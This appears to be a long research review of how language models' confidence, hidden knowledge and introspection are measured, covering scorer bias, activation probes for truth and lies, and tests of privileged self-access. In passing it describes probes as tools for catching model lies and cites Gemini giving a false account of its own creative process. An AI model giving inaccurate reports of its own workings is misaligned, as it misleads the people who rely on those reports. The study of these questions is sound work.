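An open question has no pair of possible answers from which to calculate d′. Researchers can get around this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories, but then d′ and meta-d′ both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so their ratio (the M-ratio) is usually close to 1. The first version reported 16 M-ratios for trivia, covering four models at four temperatures, all between 0.85 and 1.12. Differences within such a narrow range are a poor basis for ranking models.

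The second version replaced the M-ratio with normalized metacognitive information, and the finding reversed. Figures in the first version are enough to show how. That version divides each model's trivia answers at a temperature of 1 into four equal groups, from least to most confident, and reports the accuracy of each group. The table combines the published M-ratios with values calculated from those groups.

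| Model | Answers marked right | M-ratio | AUROC | Normalized metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 assistant | 60% | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 assistant | 54% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 base | 43% | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Mistral assistant | 43% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

Mistral moves from last place to first, and Gemma drops to last. The same figures undermine the first version's practical argument for the M-ratio. Cacioli had pointed out that if each model gives only the more confident half of its answers, Gemma is right 77.4% of the time and Mistral 70.7%. But Gemma came out ahead because the program had marked 60% of all its answers right, compared with 43% of Mistral's. Leaving out the less confident half added 17 percentage points for Gemma and 28 for Mistral.

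Both versions included the claim that models that do better at the task have less efficient confidence. In the first version, the evidence was Mistral, which had the highest d′ and the lowest M-ratio. With the new measure, the less accurate models in the table had the more informative confidence. The two versions therefore differed on which models were efficient.

The scorer later turned out to have missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it was biased by answer length and some models write longer answers than others. Cacioli corrected the labels, checked them against 1,830 human judgments and withdrew the claim of a trade-off. In the third version, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information is −0.80 on trivia and 0 on the Google questions. The trivia result is not strong evidence for the old claim, because four of the 24 possible rankings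 of four models give a correlation of −0.80 or lower.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which used data from three of the same models, had already reported a grading problem. A human check of 1,200 gradings showed that the program had missed 30.1% of the matches. Cacioli assumed that these mistakes affected all conditions equally, which would lower every score but leave the order unchanged. Moving the similarity cutoff between 0.80 and 0.90 also made little difference.

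That test could not have revealed the problem. Suppose the accepted answer is "Charles Darwin" and a model writes "The author was the English naturalist Charles Darwin". The similarity formula doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total number in both texts, which gives 0.42. Unless the program removes the opening words, the answer fails at every cutoff that Cacioli tried. Counting the missed answers separately for each model would have been a better test. Cacioli had preregistered the analyses, but that didn't help because a preregistered plan can include a bad scorer.

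Several findings did survive in the third version:

- Metacognitive information still differs between models, by a factor of 1.98.
- For three of the four models it stays nearly flat as the temperature rises, even though accuracy falls.
- It ranks the models in exactly the order of how much they gain from withholding answers they are unsure of. This would happen by chance once in 24 times, so it is encouraging rather than conclusive.
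- Efficiency still depends on the subject, but the details have changed. In the first version the weakest subject varied from model to model, and now it is science and technology for all four.

The abandoned ranking had already spread to other papers. In April, Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* cited it as a finding of "fully inverted rankings". Liu and colleagues' July survey still cites it as evidence that models with a high M-ratio are better for applications that depend on confidence, though they may well have written the passage before the correction came out. The survey also contrasts M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities with 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence. It credits the higher figures to Wang and colleagues, but they match those in the first version of Cacioli's study. If open questions push the ratio toward 1, these figures can't show that token probabilities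 are the better source of confidence.

### What a scorer's mistakes do to AUROC

Scoring errors can lower a model's AUROC substantially even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers, 50 of them confidently, and 40 wrong answers, 10 of them confidently. Its AUROC is 0.79. If the scorer mistakenly marks 20 of the confident right answers as wrong, perhaps because the model gave them in long sentences, that leaves 40 answers marked right, 30 of them confident, and 60 marked wrong, 30 of them confident. The AUROC falls to 0.63.

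Normalized metacognitive information suffers even more. It falls from 0.26 to 0.05, so replacing the metric doesn't protect a study from its scorer.

The direction of the error depends on which answers the scorer gets wrong:

| What the scorer does | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| Grades everything correctly | 0.79 |
| Misses a third of the right answers, regardless of confidence | 0.69 |
| Misses 20 confident right answers | 0.63 |
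| Misses the 10 hesitant right answers | 0.90 |

In the last case, the model looks much better at judging its answers than it is, because the scorer mistakenly marked wrong 10 correct answers in which the model had low confidence.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out the general rule. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the scorer's mistakes have nothing to do with confidence, their formula simplifies to

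measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

Random mistakes therefore pull the result toward 0.5. In the second row of the table, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.67, which gives 0.69. The pull is equally strong for every method of measuring confidence on the same answers, so a study comparing, say, token probabilities with stated confidence should still rank them correctly given enough data. If the mistakes are related to confidence, the formula no longer holds and the ranking can change.

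Comparisons between models are less reliable than this suggests, because *a* and *b* can differ between models. Two models could each get 60 out of 100 answers right and have a true AUROC of 0.79. If the scorer randomly misses 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of the other's, as it did for two of Cacioli's models, their AUROCs will appear to be 0.66 and 0.71. The accuracy ranking can also reverse. A model that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 33% of the time if the scorer missed 53% of its right answers, while a model that is right 60% of the time would appear to be right 44% of the time if the scorer missed 26%.

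### Answer length

Cacioli's scorer was not unusual. Many studies of confidence have used ROUGE-L, a measure developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order. Its F1 version combines the fraction of the model's words and the fraction of the reference's words that belong to this sequence.

If the reference answer is "Charles Darwin", a correct eight-word sentence that includes both words scores 0.40 for word overlap, while the wrong answer "Charles Dickens" scores 0.50. Researchers count an answer as right if it scores above some cutoff, and Santilli and colleagues found cutoffs from 0.1 to 1.0 in earlier papers. The sentence about Darwin counts as right with a cutoff of 0.3 but wrong with the common cutoff of 0.5.

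Some confidence measures are also biased by length. Multiplying the token probabilities gives long answers low confidence, as the robe question showed. If the scorer also tends to mark correct long answers wrong, this measure appears to predict errors that exist only in the grading.

Santilli and colleagues tested this by keeping the answers and confidence scores the same and changing only the scorer. They compared eight ways of measuring uncertainty across four models, four sets of questions and seven scorers, and the ranking of the eight changed with the scorer. Answer length alone, used as a measure of uncertainty, did about as well as serious methods when the scorer compared words, but came last when a language model graded the answers. Four human annotators judged each of 450 answers, and their judgments agreed most closely with those of the language-model graders.

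*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about programs for detecting hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Such programs often use signals of uncertainty from the model itself. The researchers scored answers from a Llama model and a Mistral model first with ROUGE-L and then with GPT-4o mini. These are the AUROCs of four detection methods for Mistral on questions from Google searches:

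| Detection method | Graded with ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (from activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (from activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (from the variety of meanings in repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy ranks last of the four with one scorer and first with the other. A team using ROUGE-L could have concluded that Mistral's token probabilities predict its errors very well, while a team using GPT-4o mini could have concluded that they are barely better than guessing.

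The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but it calculates this by dividing by the lower number. Measured against the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama on the same questions, perplexity hardly changed (0.709 to 0.700), and on trivia it improved from 0.733 to 0.789.

To find out which scorer was more accurate, the researchers had three people grade 200 of Mistral's answers. The graders agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" marks and 74% of GPT-4o mini's. Both scorers would probably do better on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many on which they disagreed, but GPT-4o mini is still clearly closer to human judgment.

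Getting models to answer briefly can reduce the problem. When the researchers put five examples of well-formatted answers in the prompt, the gap between the scorers mostly shrank for Llama, but for Mistral's perplexity the average gap only fell from 0.168 to 0.161. Part of the improvement may come from answers that match the expected format better but are no more accurate.

The two papers disagree about whether an answer's length is a real sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple statistics, such as the average length of a model's answers and how much it varies, can rival complex detectors. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last when they used the more reliable graders. The difference may come from their prompt, which asked for one brief but complete sentence and so left less room for length to vary meaningfully.

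### Language models as graders

Using a language model as the scorer is usually an improvement, but it also creates problems. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a person and then three models graded the same 200 answers to questions about medical images. The person marked 52.5% of them right, compared with 50.0% for GPT-5 mini, 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't make them correct, and taking a majority vote among them brought no demonstrated improvement. Running the same grader twice with the same instructions also gave slightly different labels.

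Another problem arises when one model supplies both the confidence and the grades. The model may confidently give a common misconception as its answer and then grade it as correct, so its misplaced confidence counts as good self-knowledge. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the results, though they expect the effect to be limited as long as the grader rarely makes mistakes.

In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author checked 420 automatic labels by hand and disagreed with 42. Of those, 35 were parsing errors from a single experiment. Human graders also disagree with each other. When five people independently labeled 600 items for the same benchmark, all five agreed on 85.5% of them. A difference of a few hundredths in AUROC between two models could therefore disappear if someone else did the grading.

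## Does information inside a model count as something the model knows?

Researchers who use the same grades and metrics can still disagree about what a model knows if some look at its activations and others at its replies. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both right. But BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" only 1%. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet when the researchers used a probe to score six possible answers from the model's activations, both right answers scored higher than all four wrong ones.

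Whether Gemma knows who makes the bus depends on the standard:

| Standard for "the model knows" | What happened | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the information from the activations | The probe ranked both right answers first | "Gemma knows who makes the bus" |
| The model uses the information | Gemma still mostly answered "BMW" | "Gemma has the information but doesn't use it" |
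| The model can say it | "Volvo" had a probability of 1% | "Gemma doesn't know who makes the bus" |

This example is about a bus, but the same disagreement arises over self-knowledge, where the information inside the model is that its own answer is wrong.

### How researchers train and test a probe

The simplest probe takes the activations at one layer and one token, a list of numbers *h*, and turns them into a probability:

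*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for truth, researchers proceed like this:

1. They collect statements or answers and label each one true or false.
2. They run the model on each one and save the activations.
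3. They adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true examples and low for the false ones. The model itself doesn't change.
4. They test the probe on examples they left out of the training.

A probe that scores well on the test has found some difference in the activations that correlates with the labels, but that difference may not be truth. If most of the true sentences were longer, for example, the probe could succeed by detecting length.

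The choice of layer and token can also inflate the score. A model has dozens of layers, and if a team tries them all on the test examples and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data, avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate set of examples.

### Azaria and Mitchell, and a reply

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on two small, long-outdated models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. They wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, about half of them true, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They trained their probe, a small neural network rather than a simple formula, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one topic.

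At the best layer, the probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. Azaria and Mitchell checked whether the probe was simply memorizing. It fitted 86% of its training examples with the real labels, but only 62.5% with randomly shuffled labels.

Results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, the part of the experiment closest to self-knowledge. Accuracy at the best layer was 64%, or 71% after the researchers adjusted the cutoff between "true" and "false", and the best layer had changed. GPT-4 got 84% just by reading the sentences. The word "lying" in the title is also too strong, because a liar believes the opposite of what he says, and the sentences were labeled only as true or false.

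In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similarly good results, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. But when they tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%, since it would be wrong wherever it had been right before. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60% when they added the original versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data.

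They argue that adding negations to the training data would not fully solve the problem, because researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with certainty, and for those sentences truth coincides with many other properties. A probe that detected whether a sentence was "true and commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks" would score just as well on the test as one that detected truth. More varied data would rule out some of these properties but not all of them.

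A method by Burns and colleagues avoids labels by using pairs made of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives the sentence a probability *p*₊ and the negation *p*₋, training minimizes

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. But a probe can satisfy both perfectly without learning anything about truth, by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Levinstein and Herrmann got nearly this result when they tried the method on short factual sentences. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 57%.

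These failures show only that particular probes did not find a general representation of truth. One may still exist, and Levinstein and Herrmann expect more varied training to produce better probes. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on altered versions of their sentences and concluded that what the probes detect relies on superficial resemblance.

### Where the information is, and how far it carries

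A probe can also fail because researchers read the activations at the wrong token. Suppose a model replies, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Many researchers had used the last token of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used "Hartford" instead. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, on questions about whom a pronoun refers to (the WinoBias dataset), and on math.

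| Source of the confidence score | Trivia | Pronouns | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On trivia questions, a team that probed only the last token would have reported that activations are less informative than token probabilities. Much of the information is also available before the model writes anything, when it can only concern how well the model handles that kind of question.

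The probes did not carry over well from one task to another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most probes did better than guessing, but they rarely did better than token probabilities, which need no training. The exceptions mainly involved tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This is compatible with Azaria and Mitchell's success on new topics, because all six of their topics tested factual recall. But it undermines the idea of a single internal signal for truth, although Orgad and colleagues cite work by Bürger and colleagues as evidence that more diverse training data can help probes carry over.

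The main evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes from another experiment. The researchers had the model answer each question 30 times and let the probe pick one of the answers. On questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the model's ordinary answer to such a question is nearly always wrong, so almost any other way of choosing would do better. But the probe can't have relied on the difficulty of the question, because all 30 answers were to the same question.

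### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues turned this finding into a definition. For a given question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on where the scores come from. The Volvo question has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Token probabilities rank three of the pairs correctly, for a *K* of 0.375. P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer true, gives 0.625, and the probe gives 1. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if scores from its activations give a higher average *K* than any score from its token probabilities. P(True) counts as a token-probability score because an observer can obtain it without looking inside the model.

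The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if the model had not produced it, and used a language model to score the answers. The probe had the highest average *K* for every model and type of question. Its average *K* was 40% higher than that of the best alternative overall, 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama. These are relative figures, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

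For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This result is more convincing because the probe's positive examples were mostly answers the model gives readily. A probe that had only learned to recognize likely answers would have ranked these very unlikely ones near the bottom.

The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on graded answers while token probabilities and P(True) had no such training. Some of the 40% may therefore come from this training rather than from a gap between what the model contains and what it expresses. Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that the benefit of such training can be large.

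Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers gave a small practical gain, raising average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer. Readers told that models contain 40% more knowledge than they express might expect a much larger gain than 2.5 percentage points.

### Mistakes that look like knowledge

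A probe can rank answers well and still misclassify right answers as wrong. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 47%, "Volvo" 8% and "BMW" 2%. The order is perfect, but a 50% cutoff would have rejected all six answers, including the right ones.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that how well errors can be detected depends heavily on the kind of error. Some errors come from an association the model learned in training, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which is the wrong city but has strong links to him. Other errors have no such basis, as when a model is asked to name the father of an obscure person and just produces a common name.

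Cheang and colleagues traced how information about the subject of the question reaches the token where the model produces its answer. In Llama 3 8B, the flow was equally strong for correct answers and for errors based on associations, but weak for other errors. When little information about the subject arrives, the activations depend mostly on the wording of the prompt, which is much the same each time, so these other errors form a cluster that a probe can easily find.

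They then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each with 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. These are the AUROCs for telling errors from correct answers:

| Detection method | Llama: no association | Llama: association | Mistral: no association | Mistral: association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
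| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

A study could report that Llama's activations reveal its errors if its questions mostly produce baseless guesses, or that they mostly don't if more of the errors are of the Chicago kind. The popularity row uses only the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, and nothing from the model, yet its AUROC of 0.87 is not far behind the probe's. Much of what looks like self-knowledge about baseless guesses may therefore be information about which subjects are obscure.

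The same division appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on errors without associations, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It refused only 28% of questions that led to association-based errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it could answer correctly. In earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, probes similarly identified questions on which a model gives many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) much better than questions on which it consistently gives the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

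The October 2025 preprint's title stated that language models "do NOT really know" what they don't know. The version published in July 2026 turns the title into a question and adds that internal states "mainly" reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. Its abstract similarly uses "primarily". The qualified wording fits the data better, because an AUROC of 0.69 is poor but still above guessing. Parts of the revised text are still too strong, such as the statement that probes capture whether a model draws on its knowledge, "not whether its outputs are factually correct".

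The findings of Gekhman and Cheang may be compatible, even though "BMW" seems to be exactly the kind of association-based error that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect. Gekhman's probe compared several answers to the same question, while Cheang's had to judge one answer at a time across many questions. The activations may contain enough information for a probe to rank "Volvo" above "BMW" without reliably indicating that "BMW" is wrong.

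### Correctness or the model's own opinion?

Even a probe that predicts correctness well may instead be detecting whether the model would call its answer correct. The two usually agree, so ordinary test data can't separate them. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where they conflict.

Lu had four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answer math problems and questions about film actors eight times each. From each question that had drawn both right and wrong answers, Lu took one of each and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Only fairly confident judgments counted. This gave four groups:

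| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Comparing groups B and C can show whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's opinion. Group B contains correct answers that the model rejects, and group C contains wrong answers that it confirms, such as 197 for 14 × 14. A probe for correctness should score B above C, whereas a probe for the model's opinion should do the opposite. Lu read the activations at the end of each answer, before the model had seen the request for a judgment.

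The usual kind of probe, which takes the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, followed the model's opinion. With training on one subject and testing on the other, it ranked C above B in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. Lu then used the average activations of the four groups to separate the two influences:

opinion direction = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

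correctness direction = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The opinion direction compares accepted with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness direction compares correct with incorrect answers while holding acceptance fixed. On the conflicting cases from the other subject, the opinion direction predicted the model's opinion with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44, all worse than guessing, possibly because the two directions overlap and a score along one partly reflects the other. The difference between the directions remained when Lu corrected for answer length and probability.

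These cases are unusual by design. If a model judges 85 of its 100 answers correctly, a probe that copies its judgments will score 85% on ordinary data but get the other 15 wrong, and Lu's test uses only those 15. The study covers only simple averages of activations in fairly small models, so other probes might still isolate correctness. But it does show that a probe's success on a new subject doesn't establish that it detects truth.

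A probe that tracks what a model believes, whether or not it is true, is the better tool for catching lies. It is unsuited to catching mistakes, which requires a probe whose output differs from the model's belief when that belief is wrong.

### Must the model be able to use the information?

People often know things they can't produce on demand, which is a reason to count whatever a probe can read as knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. A person in that state may pick the name out of a list at once, and few would say she didn't know it. Counting this information also matters for safety, because information that never appears in a model's replies today might surface later, for instance after further training. Someone assessing what a model could reveal should therefore not treat it as absent.

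The objection is that a probe's correct answers may come from the probe rather than from the model's knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who makes excellent stock forecasts by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle doesn't believe these forecasts, and he goes on buying the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from activations that the model itself treats differently. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan points out that an encyclopedia also contains information, but people who say "Wikipedia knew" something are speaking figuratively.

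At the other extreme, one could require that the model can say what it knows. This standard suits people who see only the model's replies, such as a clinician who needs a warning and can't train a probe. The model can also use what it states for almost any further purpose, because it can reason from its own text. But the standard makes knowledge depend on how someone asks. Although rewording the instructions made little difference in Xia and colleagues' tests, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* that trivial changes to a prompt considerably altered which knowledge gaps a method detected. The standard also excludes knowledge that shows only in behavior, as when a monkey skips the trials it would fail.

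Requiring that the model use the information avoids both problems, and probably comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann draw on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation. For activations to represent something, they must carry information about it, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent it. A language model could meet these conditions even though it only predicts text. Azaria and Mitchell note that after "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people used to believe this, so tracking which statements are false would help the model predict text. Whether a given model does so has to be tested.

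Most of the evidence from probes doesn't settle whether a model knows the information inside it. Orgad, Gekhman and their colleagues used a probe to pick better answers, which shows that researchers can use the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers or its judgments of them change accordingly. Lu lists this experiment among the next steps. Even a positive result would need a comparison with other changes of the same size, because a large enough disturbance to the activations can alter a model's answers regardless of what information it affects.

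## Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Even if a model has and uses correct information about itself, an outsider may have the same information. To show privileged access, researchers therefore need to show that an outsider, usually a second model, does worse at the same predictions about the first model. The conclusion depends on which outsider they choose and what information they give it.

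*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) builds this comparison into its definition of introspection. A model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails too, because the model could have learned it from its training data or prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may pass, but not if the training data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, because another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

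### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's response would be if the prompt were "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, and whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

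The main experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers recorded how Llama 3.1 70B responded to many prompts.
2. They fine-tuned Llama on 30,000 questions about its own responses.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's responses.
4. They asked both models about Llama's responses to types of prompt that had not appeared in the training.

They then swapped the models' roles. Each model was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it, so one model being the better predictor overall can't explain the result.

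| Model whose responses are the target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

As the outsider, GPT-4o levelled off at 35.2% accuracy after about 10,000 examples, so more examples probably would not have helped. The models also needed training to predict themselves. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

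Another experiment tested whether the models had merely memorized a description of themselves. The researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without giving it any new questions about itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, a memorized description would have matched the old behavior better. Instead, the model's predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

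The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models could not do better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. GPT-3.5's advantage over outsiders was only 0.8 percentage points. There was also no advantage in predicting whether the model would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", which matters more for safety. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

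Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Llama may internally work out that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the second letter. This would explain the failures on long responses, since a model can't compose a whole film review before producing its first token. It would also explain why Llama predicts its own responses better than GPT-4o does, since Llama can run the same computation that produces them and GPT-4o can't.

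In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) similarly accepts that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think it shows that they are aware of how they process information.

### Outsiders that resemble the model

GPT-4o may predict Llama's behavior poorly simply because the two models come from different companies and differ in many ways. A model nearly identical to Llama would have been a more demanding comparison. The definition in *Looking Inward* also requires an outsider with all of the model's training data, but GPT-4o had only examples of Llama's behavior, which Binder and colleagues assumed to be roughly equivalent to having that data.

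*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, including copies of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. None of the models was trained to predict itself.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct preference comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

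direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The stated preference comes from the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match a near-twin's.

On the 294 pairs that the models disagreed about, a model's stated preferences correlated about as well with the direct preferences of its near-twins and other close relatives as with its own. The correlation with unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. No correlation was above 0.25, even within a single model. After the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, the correlation within a model was slightly lower than the pattern across models would predict.

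In the second experiment, models were asked which of two words better continued a text. The texts included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models can't agree simply because both are right, and the result was the same.

This comparison is better controlled than Binder and colleagues', but it tests something different. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, so a model can answer it from what it has learned about grammar and has no particular reason to use its own probabilities. The result is strong evidence that linguists can't treat a model's stated judgments as a readout of its probabilities, but weaker evidence that a model couldn't report those probabilities if asked or trained to. Song and colleagues mention the lack of fine-tuning as a possible reason for the different results, and accept that larger closed models might do better.

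Later tests with trained models have not settled the question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behavior, and also trained each to judge the same kind of claims about the other. For both models, the outsider did as well as the model itself. But these models are small, and GPT-3.5's tiny advantage in the original experiment suggests that weak models may lack an ability that stronger ones have.

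*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result for explanations rather than predictions. A separate model predicted a target model's behavior with the help of an explanation, and the target's own explanations helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the target's written reasoning, which the other models could not see, but the Gemma 3 models had the same advantage and don't reason before answering. The other models all came from different model families, so explanations from a nearly identical model might have helped just as much.

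Blandfort and Pawar did not train an outsider. They argue that other models' actual behavior is a stronger control than an imitator trained on a limited number of examples.

### What should count as introspection?

Researchers can agree on what a model did and still disagree on whether it introspected. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose what they call a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

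Comșa and Shanahan apply their definition of introspection to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then, describing its creative process, said it had "read the poem aloud several times". It could not have done this, and they conclude that it was most likely imitating human writers. In the other, Gemini estimated its own temperature. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence on which Gemini based its estimate.

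*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second example is not introspection. Under its definition, introspection must give more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's estimate doesn't qualify, because another model can make an equally reliable estimate from the same sentence.

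This dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, since both sides accept that Gemini infers its temperature from its own text. Comșa and Shanahan follow philosophers who think people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. No experiment with temperature could show that they are using the word wrongly. But the stricter definition is more useful for oversight, because a model's report adds nothing if a second model can get the same information from a transcript.

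The stricter definition depends on what the third party can see. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could reason about its sentence in text hidden from the user. It would then have an advantage over the user, but not over the developer, who can read that text.

The answer also depends on whether the third party can run the model. Anyone with access to Llama can enter "Near the summits of Mount" and look at the second character of the output. This takes about as much compute as asking Llama for a prediction, and at a temperature of 0 this method should be right every time. By that standard, Llama's 48.5% accuracy does not count as introspection, even though GPT-4o did worse.

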